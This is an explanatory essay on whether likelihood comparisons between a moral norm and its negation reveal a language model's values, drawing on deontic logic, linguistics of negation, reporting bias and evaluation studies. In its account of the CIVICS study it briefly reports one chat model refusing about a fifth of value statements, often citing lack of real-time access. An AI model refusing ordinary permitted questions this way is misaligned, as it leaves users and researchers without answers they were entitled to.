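# How reliable are likelihood comparisons between a norm and its negation for checking a language model's values?

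## What is compared and what the comparison is meant to show

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them for advice on moral and political questions, among others, so researchers want to know which values their answers tend to express. Researchers can ask the model directly, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to a norm and its negation. A norm is a statement of what someone should, must or may do, or of what is right or wrong. The two sentences differ only in the negation and form a polarity pair. If the model gives "You should keep promises" a higher probability than "You should not keep promises", the researcher classifies it as favouring keeping promises.

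Treating the likelier sentence as the model's view relies on several separate claims. To distinguish them, one first has to know what the likelihoods are.

### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

Models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters: often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to 1. The probability of a whole sentence then follows from the chain rule of probability:

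P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". For "You should keep promises" the rule multiplies the probability of "You" at the start of a text by that of "should" after "You", and so on to the end. Such products shrink fast. Ten tokens with a probability of one in ten each already give one in ten billion, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

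log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

This is the sentence's log-probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2.3 means one sentence is about ten times as likely as the other.

The meaning of such a number depends on how far developers have trained the model. They first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. A base model's probability for "You should keep promises" is roughly an estimate of how often that sentence would appear in text like its training text, whether the words come from a priest, a contract lawyer or a villain in a novel. After post-training, the text that follows a user's message belongs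 to one character, the assistant, so the probabilities there are closer to a forecast of what the assistant will reply. A bare sentence with no user message before it is an unusual input for a post-trained model, because the extra training mostly shaped what comes after such messages.

### Three scores

The comparison described at the start uses what may be called the sentence score:

sentence score = log P(norm) − log P(negation)

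A positive score means the model assigns the norm a higher probability than its negation. Both sentences in the example begin with "You should", so those terms cancel, and the score depends only on the probabilities of "keep promises" and "not keep promises" after that opening. The extra token in the negated sentence multiplies its probability by another factor below 1, although the words after "not" may be likelier than they would have been without it.

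Many studies ask a question instead and look at the first word of the reply. That gives an answer-word score:

answer-word score = log P(yes | prompt) − log P(no | prompt)

The same comparison also appears as a normalised ratio, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), which runs from 0 to 1 with a tie at 0.5. It carries the same information as the answer-word score A, since the ratio equals 1 / (1 + e^(−A)). Neither form shows how much probability "yes" and "no" had in total. A model that gives them 0.6 and 0.3 gets a ratio of 0.67, and so does one that gives them 0.0002 and 0.0001 and would almost certainly have started its reply with another word. A minor practical problem is that "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, so the evaluator has to decide which to count.

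The agreement rate does without token probabilities altogether. The researcher samples a number of full replies, and a person or another model sorts them:

agreement rate = replies that agree / replies sampled

If a model always began with "yes" or "no" and never reversed that answer, its agreement rate over many replies would approach P(yes). Real replies hedge, refuse or reason before they answer, so the agreement rate differs from P(yes).

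This example uses invented numbers for the norm "You should lie to protect a friend". Suppose that after "You should" a model gives "lie" a probability of 0.0002, and then "to protect a friend" 0.001. For the negation, it gives "not" 0.05, then "lie" 0.002, then "to protect a friend" 0.0004. The products are 0.0000002 for the norm and 0.00000004 for its negation, so the norm is five times as likely and the sentence score is about +1.6.

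The same model can also be asked about the norm with the question "Do you agree with the following statement?" Suppose "yes" gets a probability of 0.12, "no" gets 0.28, and the other 0.60 goes to openings such as "It" and "That". The ratio of "yes" to the two answers combined is 0.30 and the answer-word score is about −0.85, so the model now seems to be against lying for a friend. Suppose also that, in a sample of 100 full replies, 12 start with "yes", 28 with "no" and 60 with something else. If 33 of those 60 go on to agree, 7 disagree and 20 take no side, the agreement rate is 45 in 100. Excluding the 20 that take no side raises the rate to 45 in 80, or 56 per cent, which puts the model narrowly in favour again.

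The sentence score measures how likely a sentence is to appear in text, the answer-word score measures how likely a reply is to start with a given answer word, and the agreement rate measures how often replies end up agreeing with the norm. These calculations are correct, but showing that any of them measures what the model values takes a further argument.

### Why researchers use probabilities at all

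One reason to compare sentence likelihoods instead of sampling replies is that it takes less computation. Scoring a sentence takes one pass through the model, while a hundred replies of two hundred tokens take twenty thousand generation steps, and a judge then has to read them. Likelihoods can also be computed for base models, which don't reliably answer questions and may continue a question with more questions, and for models that would refuse to answer.

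*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) used both approaches on the same material, which helps show how much that last advantage is worth. The team collected 699 statements on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy from governments, news agencies, political parties and advocacy groups, in five languages and nine national contexts. They put the statements to five post-trained chat models, giving the non-English ones both in the original and in English translation, and had one of the five, Command-R, sort the written replies. They counted 351 refusals, under 6 per cent of the roughly 6,300 replies, but 257 came from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which refused about one time in five. Refusals also varied with the language of the prompt. German statements drew 77 in English translation and 29 in German. Qwen's most common stated reason was that it had no access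 to real-time information, which has little to do with values. An agreement rate computed on the remaining replies therefore covers a different set of statements for each model, whereas "yes" and "no" have a probability after every prompt. It is less clear whether that probability tells us much about a question the model would have declined.

For the probability half of the study, Pistilli and colleagues used seven base models, among them Llama 3 in two sizes. They computed an answer-word score but no sentence score, and they negated the question rather than the statement. Three positive framings asked whether the statement was accurate, whether it was true and whether the model agreed with it. Three negative framings asked whether it was inaccurate, whether it was false and whether the model disagreed with it. They counted a model as agreeing if "Yes" was more probable than "No" on most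 of the positive framings and "No" was more probable than "Yes" on most of the negative ones. The reverse pattern counted as disagreement, and anything else as "neutral". In a footnote, they warn that "agree" is an anthropomorphic label that means only that one word had a higher log-probability.

"Neutral" was the most common rating across models and languages, followed by "agree". Each side had three framings and two possible answers, so one answer always won on each side, barring exact ties. On a literal reading of the rule, a "neutral" rating therefore means that the same answer won on both sides, even though the question had been reversed. A single framing would have recorded a confident-looking "yes" or "no" for every one of those statements. Larger models produced more agreement and more disagreement. The most common rating was "disagree" for Italian prompts and "agree" for English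 ones. Ratings varied much less in a rerun that named the topic and asked about the values in the statement.

The paper then compares the ratings of the base Llama 3 8B with the written replies of its post-trained version. In both, immigration and social welfare drew the most disagreement, and agreement was more common than disagreement. This is decent evidence that the two approaches measure something in common. But the written replies yielded fewer neutral ratings, and the overall level of agreement differed, especially on social welfare. It is hard to say why, because the model and the kind of score both changed.

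Reading the replies also shows why two models' answers differ, which probabilities alone cannot show. Given a statement that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth, Command-R called it true and cited the United Kingdom, while Mistral's model called it not universally true because the law varies between jurisdictions. Scores for the answer words would record a disagreement, but the models disagreed at most about which country the question concerns.

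### Which models still expose token probabilities

A sentence score needs the probability of text that the researcher supplies, while an answer-word score needs only the probabilities of the first token the model would write. Commercial providers have mostly offered only first-token probabilities, and several have been withdrawing them.

OpenAI's chat reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes an option that returns log-probabilities for output tokens, which is enough only for an answer-word score. Many current models lack even that. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove the option from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons first, so the option cannot be used with it, but developers can switch reasoning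 off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Whatever OpenAI's motives for the restriction, reasoning does create a problem for these scores. When a model reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on the reasoning it has just written, so a score taken straight after the question describes a reply that the model would not give in normal use.

Older models offer a way around this, but they are being retired. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Its last publicly offered base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, had a shutdown date of September 28, 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a list on the company's developer forum.

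Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the request for log-probabilities as "ignored" and the matching response field as "always empty". In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (July 2025), Dong announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. Later, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but were missing from newer models. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return them.

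Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have no such limits. Whoever runs the model can read every probability it computes, as well as the internal activations that probes use. Standard software supports this. The forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* describes the settings that make Hugging Face's text-generation server return log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, which a sentence score requires. In practice, outside researchers compute sentence scores on open-weight models but have to use agreement rates for many of the best-known commercial models. A finding about one kind of score may not hold for the other.

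### The inference in six premises

Suppose a researcher gets a sentence score of +1.6 for some norm and concludes that the model moderately favours it. That conclusion relies on six premises. With small changes, the same premises apply to answer-word scores and agreement rates, because in those measures the opposition is in the question or the possible replies.

1. The two sentences are real opposites, so that favouring one amounts to rejecting the other. "You should not" can express a prohibition or merely the absence of a duty, and only some readings give a true opposite.
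2. Their probabilities differ because of their content. If one sentence wins because its wording is more frequent or shorter, the score is about the wording.
3. The model takes in the negation. A model that handled "You should not keep promises" as a slightly longer sentence about keeping promises would still produce a score, and nothing in the score would give this away.
4. The result survives changes of question and wording that ought to be irrelevant, such as a synonym, or a question turned round so that "no" is the agreeing answer.
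5. The size of the gap means strength, so that +3 reflects a firmer commitment than +1. A researcher who reports only which sentence won can do without this premise.
6. What remains after all this is the model's own stance. It could instead be an estimate of what people usually write, or of what a listener expects an assistant to reply, and either of these could pass every test above.

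## What the negation of a norm is

"You should keep promises" can be negated in two ways. "You should not keep promises" tells people to break them. "It is not the case that you should keep promises" only denies that there is a duty, and someone can accept it while thinking that keeping promises is fine. The polarity pairs described so far use "should not", which is the natural English phrasing, but the two sentences in such a pair are not strict opposites, because someone who thinks keeping promises is optional would reject both.

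### Contraries and contradictories

Logicians call two statements contradictories if they always have opposite truth values. Contraries can't both be true but can both be false. For example, soup can't be both hot and cold, but it can be lukewarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* also define subcontraries, which can't both be false.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, has a notation for the two readings of a negated norm. O A means "A is obligatory" and ¬ means "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions of the other terms:

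- A is forbidden: O¬A
- A is permissible: P A = ¬O¬A
- A is not obligatory: ¬O A
- A is optional: ¬O A and ¬O¬A

All but "optional" go on the corners of a diagram known as the deontic square.

| | |
|---|---|
| O A (obligatory) | O¬A (forbidden) |
| P A (permissible) | ¬O A (not obligatory) |

The statements in the top row are contraries, those in the bottom row are subcontraries, and each top corner implies the one below it. Diagonally opposite corners are contradictories, so O A contradicts ¬O A, and O¬A contradicts P A. If "should" expresses O, then "should" and "should not" form the top row, and the contradictory of "You should keep promises" is ¬O A, diagonally opposite in the bottom row.

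### The optional action

Most people would reject both "You should dye your hair" and "You should not dye your hair", and they can do so consistently because they think dyeing your hair is optional.

The agreement rates for "should" and "should not" sentences therefore need not add up to 1. Suppose a respondent judges many actions and considers a fraction r of them obligatory, f forbidden and o optional, so that r + f + o = 1. The agreement rate is r for the "should" sentences and f for the "should not" sentences, and the two add up to 1 − o. With 30 obligatory actions, 20 forbidden and 50 optional, the rates are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.5 even though the respondent made no mistake. For a single action that a model always treats as optional, both rates would be zero.

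In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models "They should" and "They should not" versions of 14 dilemmas and measured how often the models agreed with each. They acknowledge that the two sentences are contraries, but still require a coherent model's two agreement rates to sum to one, because human coders found almost no replies that treated an action as permissible but not required. That is a fair defence for their dilemmas, which include whether a poor man should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. It wouldn't apply to a list of everyday norms, many of which concern optional actions. The models also had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons, and could not choose "optional". Elsewhere, Elkins and Chun do distinguish between not prohibiting an action and endorsing it. They take disagreement with "should not" to show only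 that the model does not prohibit the action, so they treat their endorsement figures as upper bounds.

A sentence score hides the optional case more thoroughly than agreement rates do. If "You should dye your hair" has a log-probability of −20 and "You should not dye your hair" has −22, the score is the difference, +2, however probable the sentence "It's up to you whether you dye your hair" is. Agreement rates can at least show that a model rejects both sentences, if someone asks it about both.

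### Which "not" English delivers

The position of "not" in an English sentence doesn't reliably show which corner of the square the sentence belongs to. In *On the scopal interaction of negation and deontic modals*, Iatridou and Zeijlstra sort verbs of duty and permission by scope, meaning whether "not" applies to the duty or to the action. With "must", "should" and "ought", it applies to the action, so "You must not leave" is a prohibition (O¬A). With "have to" and "need to", it applies to the duty, so "You don't have to leave" means there is no duty to leave (¬OA). "You need not leave" means the same.

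Other languages divide their verbs differently. German *müssen* looks like "must" but behaves like "have to" under negation, so *Hans muss nicht abfahren* means that Hans need not leave. An evaluator who translated "must not" into German word for word would turn a prohibition into the absence of a duty, and the norm and its negation would become contradictories instead of contraries. Any difference between the model's English and German scores might then come from the translation. Dutch *moeten* behaves like "must" for most speakers, and Spanish has one verb of each type.

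"May not" is more ambiguous. Iatridou and Zeijlstra hold that "not" always applies to the permission, which makes "John may not leave" a prohibition. *Modal auxiliaries and negation* classes "may" as neutral, along with "can" and "could", so "not" can apply to either the permission or the action. "You may go or you may not go, as you like" does seem to grant permission to stay. On that reading, "You may lie" and "You may not lie" are subcontraries, and both are true if lying is optional. "May not" can also express a prediction rather than a norm, as in "You may not enjoy this."

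"Should not" looks safer because it seems to express a prohibition. Homer (2015), in *Neg-raising and positive polarity*, points out that "John shouldn't jog" clashes with "it is okay if he does", as a prohibition would. Staniszewski proposes a different analysis, in which "should" has the force of "must" in positive sentences and of "may" under negation, but this also makes "John shouldn't jog" a prohibition, since it means that he isn't allowed to jog. However, a reviewer of Homer's article noted that if A says "John should jog" and B replies "No, he shouldn't", B may only be denying that John has any need to. Homer suggests that B could be objecting to A's statement and not describing John's duties, but he concedes that it would then be unclear why "No, he mustn't" doesn't work in the same way. This exception matters here because agreement rates and answer-word scores also come from replies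 to somebody else's norm.

An evaluator might try to get the contradictory by moving the "not" further out, as in "I don't think you should lie". Listeners usually hear this as "I think you should not lie". Linguists call the effect neg-raising, and according to Horn, in *The Cloud of Unknowing*, Saint Anselm had already noticed it around 1100 in the Latin *non debet peccare*, literally "he does not have a duty to sin", which people took to mean that he has a duty not to. Horn sets out an explanation by the linguist Renate Bartsch, which applied to this example runs as follows:

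1. The listener assumes that the speaker either thinks you should lie or thinks you should not.
2. The speaker denies thinking that you should.
3. The listener concludes that the speaker thinks you should not.

The assumption in step 1 excludes the speaker who has no opinion. Homer argues that "should" carries a similar assumption, that either you should or you should not, which excludes the optional case. Together, these assumptions let the "not" in "I don't think you should lie" apply to "lie". This can't happen with "have to", so "I don't think you have to marry Susan" never means that you have a duty not to. Classifying a sampled reply of "I don't think you should" as opposition will therefore usually be right, but will sometimes mistake indifference for prohibition.

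"Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" make a better pair, since "not wrong" means permissible and the two are contradictories. "Not right" is less reliable. Horn notes that people hear "She's not happy" as more than a denial that she is happy, and people tend to hear "That's not right" in the same way.

Negating a question causes a further problem for answer-word scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares questions that use "incorrect" with questions of the form "Is it not correct that ...?" and warns that the second form can sound like an invitation to say "yes". The paper is about reasoning over likelihood, not norms, but "Should you not keep your promises?" also sounds like such an invitation. A "yes" could mean that you should keep your promises or, if the question is taken literally, that you should not.

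### Conditions and conflicts

Conditional norms can be negated in even more places. "If you promised to help, you should help" could become "If you promised to help, you should not help", "If you did not promise to help, you should help", or "It is not the case that, if you promised to help, you should". In elementary logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its condition holds and its consequence fails, so the last of these implies that you did promise, which no one who disputes the norm wants to assert. Only "If you promised to help, you still don't have to", which keeps the condition and negates the duty, expresses the ordinary disagreement. It is also easy to change more than the negation, as Elkins and Chun's conditional framings show. In one, the father saves his daughter "even if" he must rob the store, and in the other he does not save her "if" he must. They therefore decline to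 attribute differences between those framings to negation alone.

Duties can also conflict. The *Deontic Logic* entry shows that the whole square depends on a single principle, ¬(O A and O¬A), which says that no one has a duty both to do something and not to do it. Without this principle, "should" and "should not" are not even contraries. Homer mentions someone who must take up arms because of duties to country and must stay home because of duties to family. He answers that these duties contradict each other only if they are of the same kind, but a bare norm in a test set rarely specifies the kind. So when a model agrees with both "You should report your brother" and "You should not report your brother", it may have failed to process the "not", or its answers may reflect two real obligations, as a thoughtful person's might.

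A model also may not treat a norm and its exact logical negation as contradictory. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) used the deontic square to test which inferences models accept as valid. One of the invalid inferences goes from "You are not required to use the internet" to "You are not allowed to use the internet". Even the best models were often inconsistent on inferences as basic as the one from "obligatory" to "permitted". These were judgements about arguments, not scores for norms, but they show that models don't reliably distinguish the corners of the square.

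### If a norm expresses an attitude

So far, norms could be treated as statements that are true or false. Expressivists, a school in moral philosophy, hold that a sentence such as "Lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, roughly disapproval of lying, rather than a belief about a moral fact. This view suits researchers who read a likelihood comparison as showing what a model is for or against, but it has a well-known difficulty explaining what "not" means in moral sentences.

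Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, warned that accepting the negation of a sentence is easily confused with merely not accepting the sentence. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, lays the problem out by placing "not" in each available position. With lying as the example:

| What Ana thinks | As disapproval | Schroeder's analysis |
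|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks lying is wrong | disapproves of lying | is for blaming for lying |
| Ana does not think lying is wrong | does not disapprove of lying | is not for blaming for lying |
| Ana thinks lying is not wrong | ? | is for not blaming for lying |
| Ana thinks not lying is wrong | disapproves of not lying | is for blaming for not lying |

"Ana disapproves of lying" has room for only two of the three negations. The gap falls on the thought that lying is permissible.

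Schroeder proves that "Lying is not wrong" can't express disapproval of something else. He assumes that disapproving of two incompatible things is inconsistent, just as believing two incompatible things is. Suppose "Lying is not wrong" expressed disapproval of x, and "Not lying is not wrong" expressed disapproval of y. Each sentence has to conflict with the one it negates, so x must be incompatible with lying, and y with not lying. But then x and y are incompatible with each other, and the two "not wrong" sentences would conflict. They don't, because anyone who thinks lying is optional accepts both.

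Most expressivists hold that "not wrong" expresses tolerance, an attitude separate from disapproval. Schroeder objects that this doesn't explain why one can't disapprove of lying and tolerate it at once. Conflicting beliefs are the same attitude toward incompatible contents, but disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes toward the same content. He finds this gap in several theories. Allan Gibbard's theory uses imaginary thinkers who have settled every question of what to do and are never neutral, so it can't distinguish "lying is not wrong" from "not lying is wrong". James Dreier fixes that by letting such thinkers be indifferent without being undecided, but Schroeder thinks Dreier also assumes, without explaining it, that disapproval and tolerance conflict. Schroeder's own solution splits disapproval into a general attitude, "being for", and an object, such as blaming people for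 lying. "Lying is not wrong" then expresses being for not blaming people for lying, which conflicts with being for blaming them in the same way that beliefs conflict.

He claims that no other solution will work, but others disagree. *Moral expressivism and sentential negation* sets three conditions for an account of negation: words must keep their meaning in negated sentences, the meaning of "not" must explain why a sentence and its negation conflict, and the account must work for any subject matter. It argues that two rival accounts meet all three. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* argues that the missing structure is in the words themselves, since "required", "permissible" and "forbidden" contain hidden quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). Horgan and Timmons turned to a kind of "not" that attaches to the predicate and forms a contrary. In *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate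 Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, Mabrito (2018) considers this solution incomplete.

A researcher doesn't have to settle this debate, because its distinctions apply whether a model's stance is more like a belief or an attitude. A sentence score is one signed number. Reading a positive value as "for" and a negative one as "against" treats the model as one of Gibbard's thinkers, who are never neutral about anything. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it could come from a model that has no view, one that considers the action optional, or one that is torn between two duties. A low probability for "Lying is wrong" shows at most that the model seldom produces the sentence, not that it tolerates lies.

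### Choosing a pair

| Pair | Logical relation | What it separates | Where an optional action goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| should / should not | contraries | obligatory from forbidden | neither sentence is true |
| required / not required | contradictories | obligatory from the rest | with forbidden actions |
| wrong / not wrong | contradictories | forbidden from the rest | with obligatory actions |
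| approve / oppose | contraries | support from opposition | neither, for someone indifferent |

No single pair separates all three positions, but combining "required / not required" with "wrong / not wrong" does. An action that is required and not wrong is obligatory, one that is wrong and not required is forbidden, and one that is neither is optional. If an action comes out as both required and wrong, there is either a conflict of duties or a model that outputs yes to every question. The two pairs can't distinguish a model that outputs no to every question from one that treats every action as optional. "Approve / oppose" avoids the word "not", and experimenters have used it to separate a stance from a habit of answering yes, but it doesn't distinguish obligatory actions from those that are good but not required.

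Apart from their logic, the words also differ in strength and in whether they commit the speaker to a view. "You should floss" is weaker than "You are required to floss", so replacing one with the other also changes the norm. Homer observes that "Hermann should marry Zelda, but I have no opinion about this marriage" sounds odd, while the same sentence with "has to" is fine. "Should" commits the speaker to a view, while "has to" can simply report a rule. This is an advantage of "should" for finding out what a model itself favours, despite its logical drawbacks.

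Experiments with people suggest that such differences are modest but not random. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants called acts "wrong" or "inappropriate" more readily than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", though the effects were small. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) had 660 people rate dilemmas in which a small wrong prevents a larger harm, and varied whether the act was legal. Legal status affected ratings of "impermissible" almost twice as much as ratings of any other term, although the interaction was not significant in their analysis by dilemma. They also cite an experiment in which more people said a runaway trolley should be diverted than said that diverting it was permissible. The square rules out this pattern, unless people took "permissible" to refer to a different set of rules.

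Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that participants condemned the harmful act more when asked whether the agent *should* do it than when asked whether it was *wrong*. They suspect that the participants were protecting their reputations. A more mundane explanation, based on the square, is that participants who thought the act optional could deny that the agent should do it without calling it wrong.

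## Why a likely sentence is not the same as an endorsed one

Even in a well-chosen polarity pair, the two sentences may differ in probability for reasons unrelated to what they recommend. One may be worded more naturally, or people may have more occasion to write it. Linguists faced a similar problem when they began using sentence probabilities to test models on grammar. Their solution works well for grammar but doesn't carry over to norms.

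### What makes a sentence likely

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from how text comes about. A writer has a message to express and either puts it into words correctly or makes a grammatical error. The probability of a string of words s adds up all the ways in which it could arise:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum covers every message m, with g = 1 for a grammatical sentence and g = 0 for an ungrammatical one. P(m) is how often people express the message, P(g | m) is how often they get its grammar right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) is how likely these exact words are, given m and g.

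Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording and that errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. Nearly all occurrences of a correct sentence s then come from people who meant its message, m*, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m*). An incorrect version s′ mostly appears when someone means m* and slips:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m*) + log ε + log A

The term A depends on how many slips are possible and how common similar messages are, and it is treated as a constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m*). The gap between the two sentences then depends on grammar alone, however rare the message is.

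Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is a reliable test of grammar only if both have the same message. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" may be likelier than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about some "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since hardly anyone writes about several moons. In the study by Hu and colleagues, models gave the grammatical sentence in a matched pair the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were pooled and scored individually. No scoring method had an AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, higher than 0.75, and guessing gives 0.5.

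Hu and colleagues don't discuss norms, but their framework has a clear implication for them. Both sentences in a polarity pair are grammatical, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m*) applies to each:

log P(norm) − log P(negation) ≈ log P(message of the norm) − log P(message of the negation)

The two sentences in a polarity pair, a norm and its negation, differ almost only in their message, whereas those in a grammar pair share the same message, so it doesn't affect the comparison. To the extent that a base model has learned the frequencies in its training text, the difference between its scores for a norm and its negation mostly measures how much more often people express one message than the other.

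A "message" here includes the choice of wording. Hu and colleagues count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as two messages, although they describe the same event. The sentence score therefore reflects both how often people express an idea and how often they choose these words for it. Either can produce a gap between the scores of a norm and its negation that has nothing to do with approval.

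### Norms that nobody needs to state

Almost everyone would agree with the sentence "You should feed your cat". Suppose it occurs only 20 times in a billion sentences of training text, because cat owners don't need to be told. "You should not feed your cat" occurs 60 times, nearly always on vets' pages about the night before an operation. A base model that has learned these invented frequencies perfectly gives the norm a sentence score of ln(20/60), or about −1.1. Every writer in the sample, including the vets, is in favour of feeding cats, but a researcher using this score would classify the model as opposed to it.

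Something similar happens when people really disagree. If h is the share of writers who hold a norm and r is how often each of them states it, and h′ and r′ are the same quantities for its opponents, then

sentence score ≈ ln(h / h′) + ln(r / r′)

Suppose 98 per cent of writers think you should wear shoes outdoors and 2 per cent think you should not, but those in the minority each write about it a hundred times as often. The first term is +3.9 and the second is −4.6, so the score is −0.7. The score contains information about what people believe, but we can't extract it because r and r′ are usually unknown.

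How often text mentions something can differ from how often it happens, an effect researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described the effect in 2013: news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs, which normally excludes the obvious. Its analysis of Wikipedia and Google Books found that writers mention an object's colour less often when such objects have one typical colour than when they come in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that the bias may explain why models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, since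 text over-represents the unlikely ones. All three papers concern facts, but norms are probably at least as affected, because people tend to state a rule when someone has broken it or might.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colour of objects and concluded that very large models escape certain kinds of reporting bias. But asking for a typical colour is closer to scoring an answer word than to scoring a whole sentence. Scale doesn't help sentence scores in the same way, because a model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce exactly how often each sentence appears in that text.

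### True sentences that are unlikely

With factual statements, researchers can check whether the more likely sentence is the true one. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". It correlated each statement's truth with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a base model from Meta, assigned to it. A correlation of 1 would mean that true statements were always more likely than false ones, and −1 would mean the reverse.

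| Statements | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | .85 | −.63 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | .95 | −.89 |

France is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", because Paris and France often appear together in text. Among negated statements, the false ones are therefore more likely than the true ones. Marks and Tegmark reported this to show that their probes of the model's internal states were tracking something other than how likely the text was.

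The result shows that a model can give a sentence high probability without accepting it, but it is weaker evidence against polarity pairs than it seems. The correlations compare different statements of the same form, such as "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Japan". A sentence score compares "Paris is in France" with its own negation, so the association between Paris and France raises both probabilities and partly cancels out.

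Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, tested a situation closer to an evaluator's. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token, so a more likely sentence has a lower perplexity. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2 a passage of evidence followed by a claim, and accepted the claim if its perplexity was below a threshold. Without evidence, "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 97, compared with 201 for the same sentence with "helps" instead of "prevents". With a threshold chosen from two labelled examples, the method classified 66.75 per cent of claims about COVID-19 correctly, compared with 58.72 per cent for always choosing the more common label.

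Then they added the negation of every claim, with the opposite label and the same evidence. Accuracy fell to 52.98 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Adding "not" did change the perplexity, by 122 on average. We can't tell from this average how often the supported sentence was the likelier one, or therefore how well a comparison within each pair would have done. But it does show that a model can give a claim and its negation very different perplexities even when those perplexities barely indicate which is correct.

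GPT-2 is very old, but newer measurements are not much more encouraging. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Plain sentence log-probability separated true from false with an AUC of 0.73 in English, 0.64 on average and 0.55 in Hindi, which is close to chance. Asking a base model a question instead does not always solve the problem. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined models' answers about the truth of statements with and without negation. Every model's internal states contained the relevant information, but several base models' answers did not use it, a problem that post-training fixed.

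### Why the two probabilities have no fixed sum

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 must give no rain 0.3, but a language model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to 1. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) proves this from the fact that the probabilities of all strings add up to 1. If any other string has a probability above zero, the probabilities of the sentence and its negation must add up to less than 1. In practice, their sum is close to zero. In the earlier example about lying to protect a friend, the two continuations of "You should" had probabilities of 0.0000002 and 0.00000004.

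Making a norm more likely doesn't have to make its negation less likely. If the preceding text is about loyalty between friends, "You should lie to protect a friend" and "You should not lie to protect a friend" can both become a thousand times as likely without changing the sentence score. Normalising the pair in the same way as "yes" and "no" gives 0.83 and 0.17. Normalising would produce two such numbers for any pair of sentences, including two questions or two lines of a song, so they needn't represent degrees of belief.

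Asher and Bhar draw a stronger conclusion, that a model whose output follows such probabilities must be logically incoherent. This assumes that the probability of a string is the model's degree of belief in what the string states. One can accept the proof but reject that assumption, and conclude instead that string probabilities are not degrees of belief. That seems the better conclusion, because a person who has never said "Grass is green" may still believe it.

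### One idea in many wordings

A model also assigns probabilities to exact wordings rather than to the ideas that beliefs are about. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so an option such as "puddle" can score higher. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed total of probability. Likewise, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

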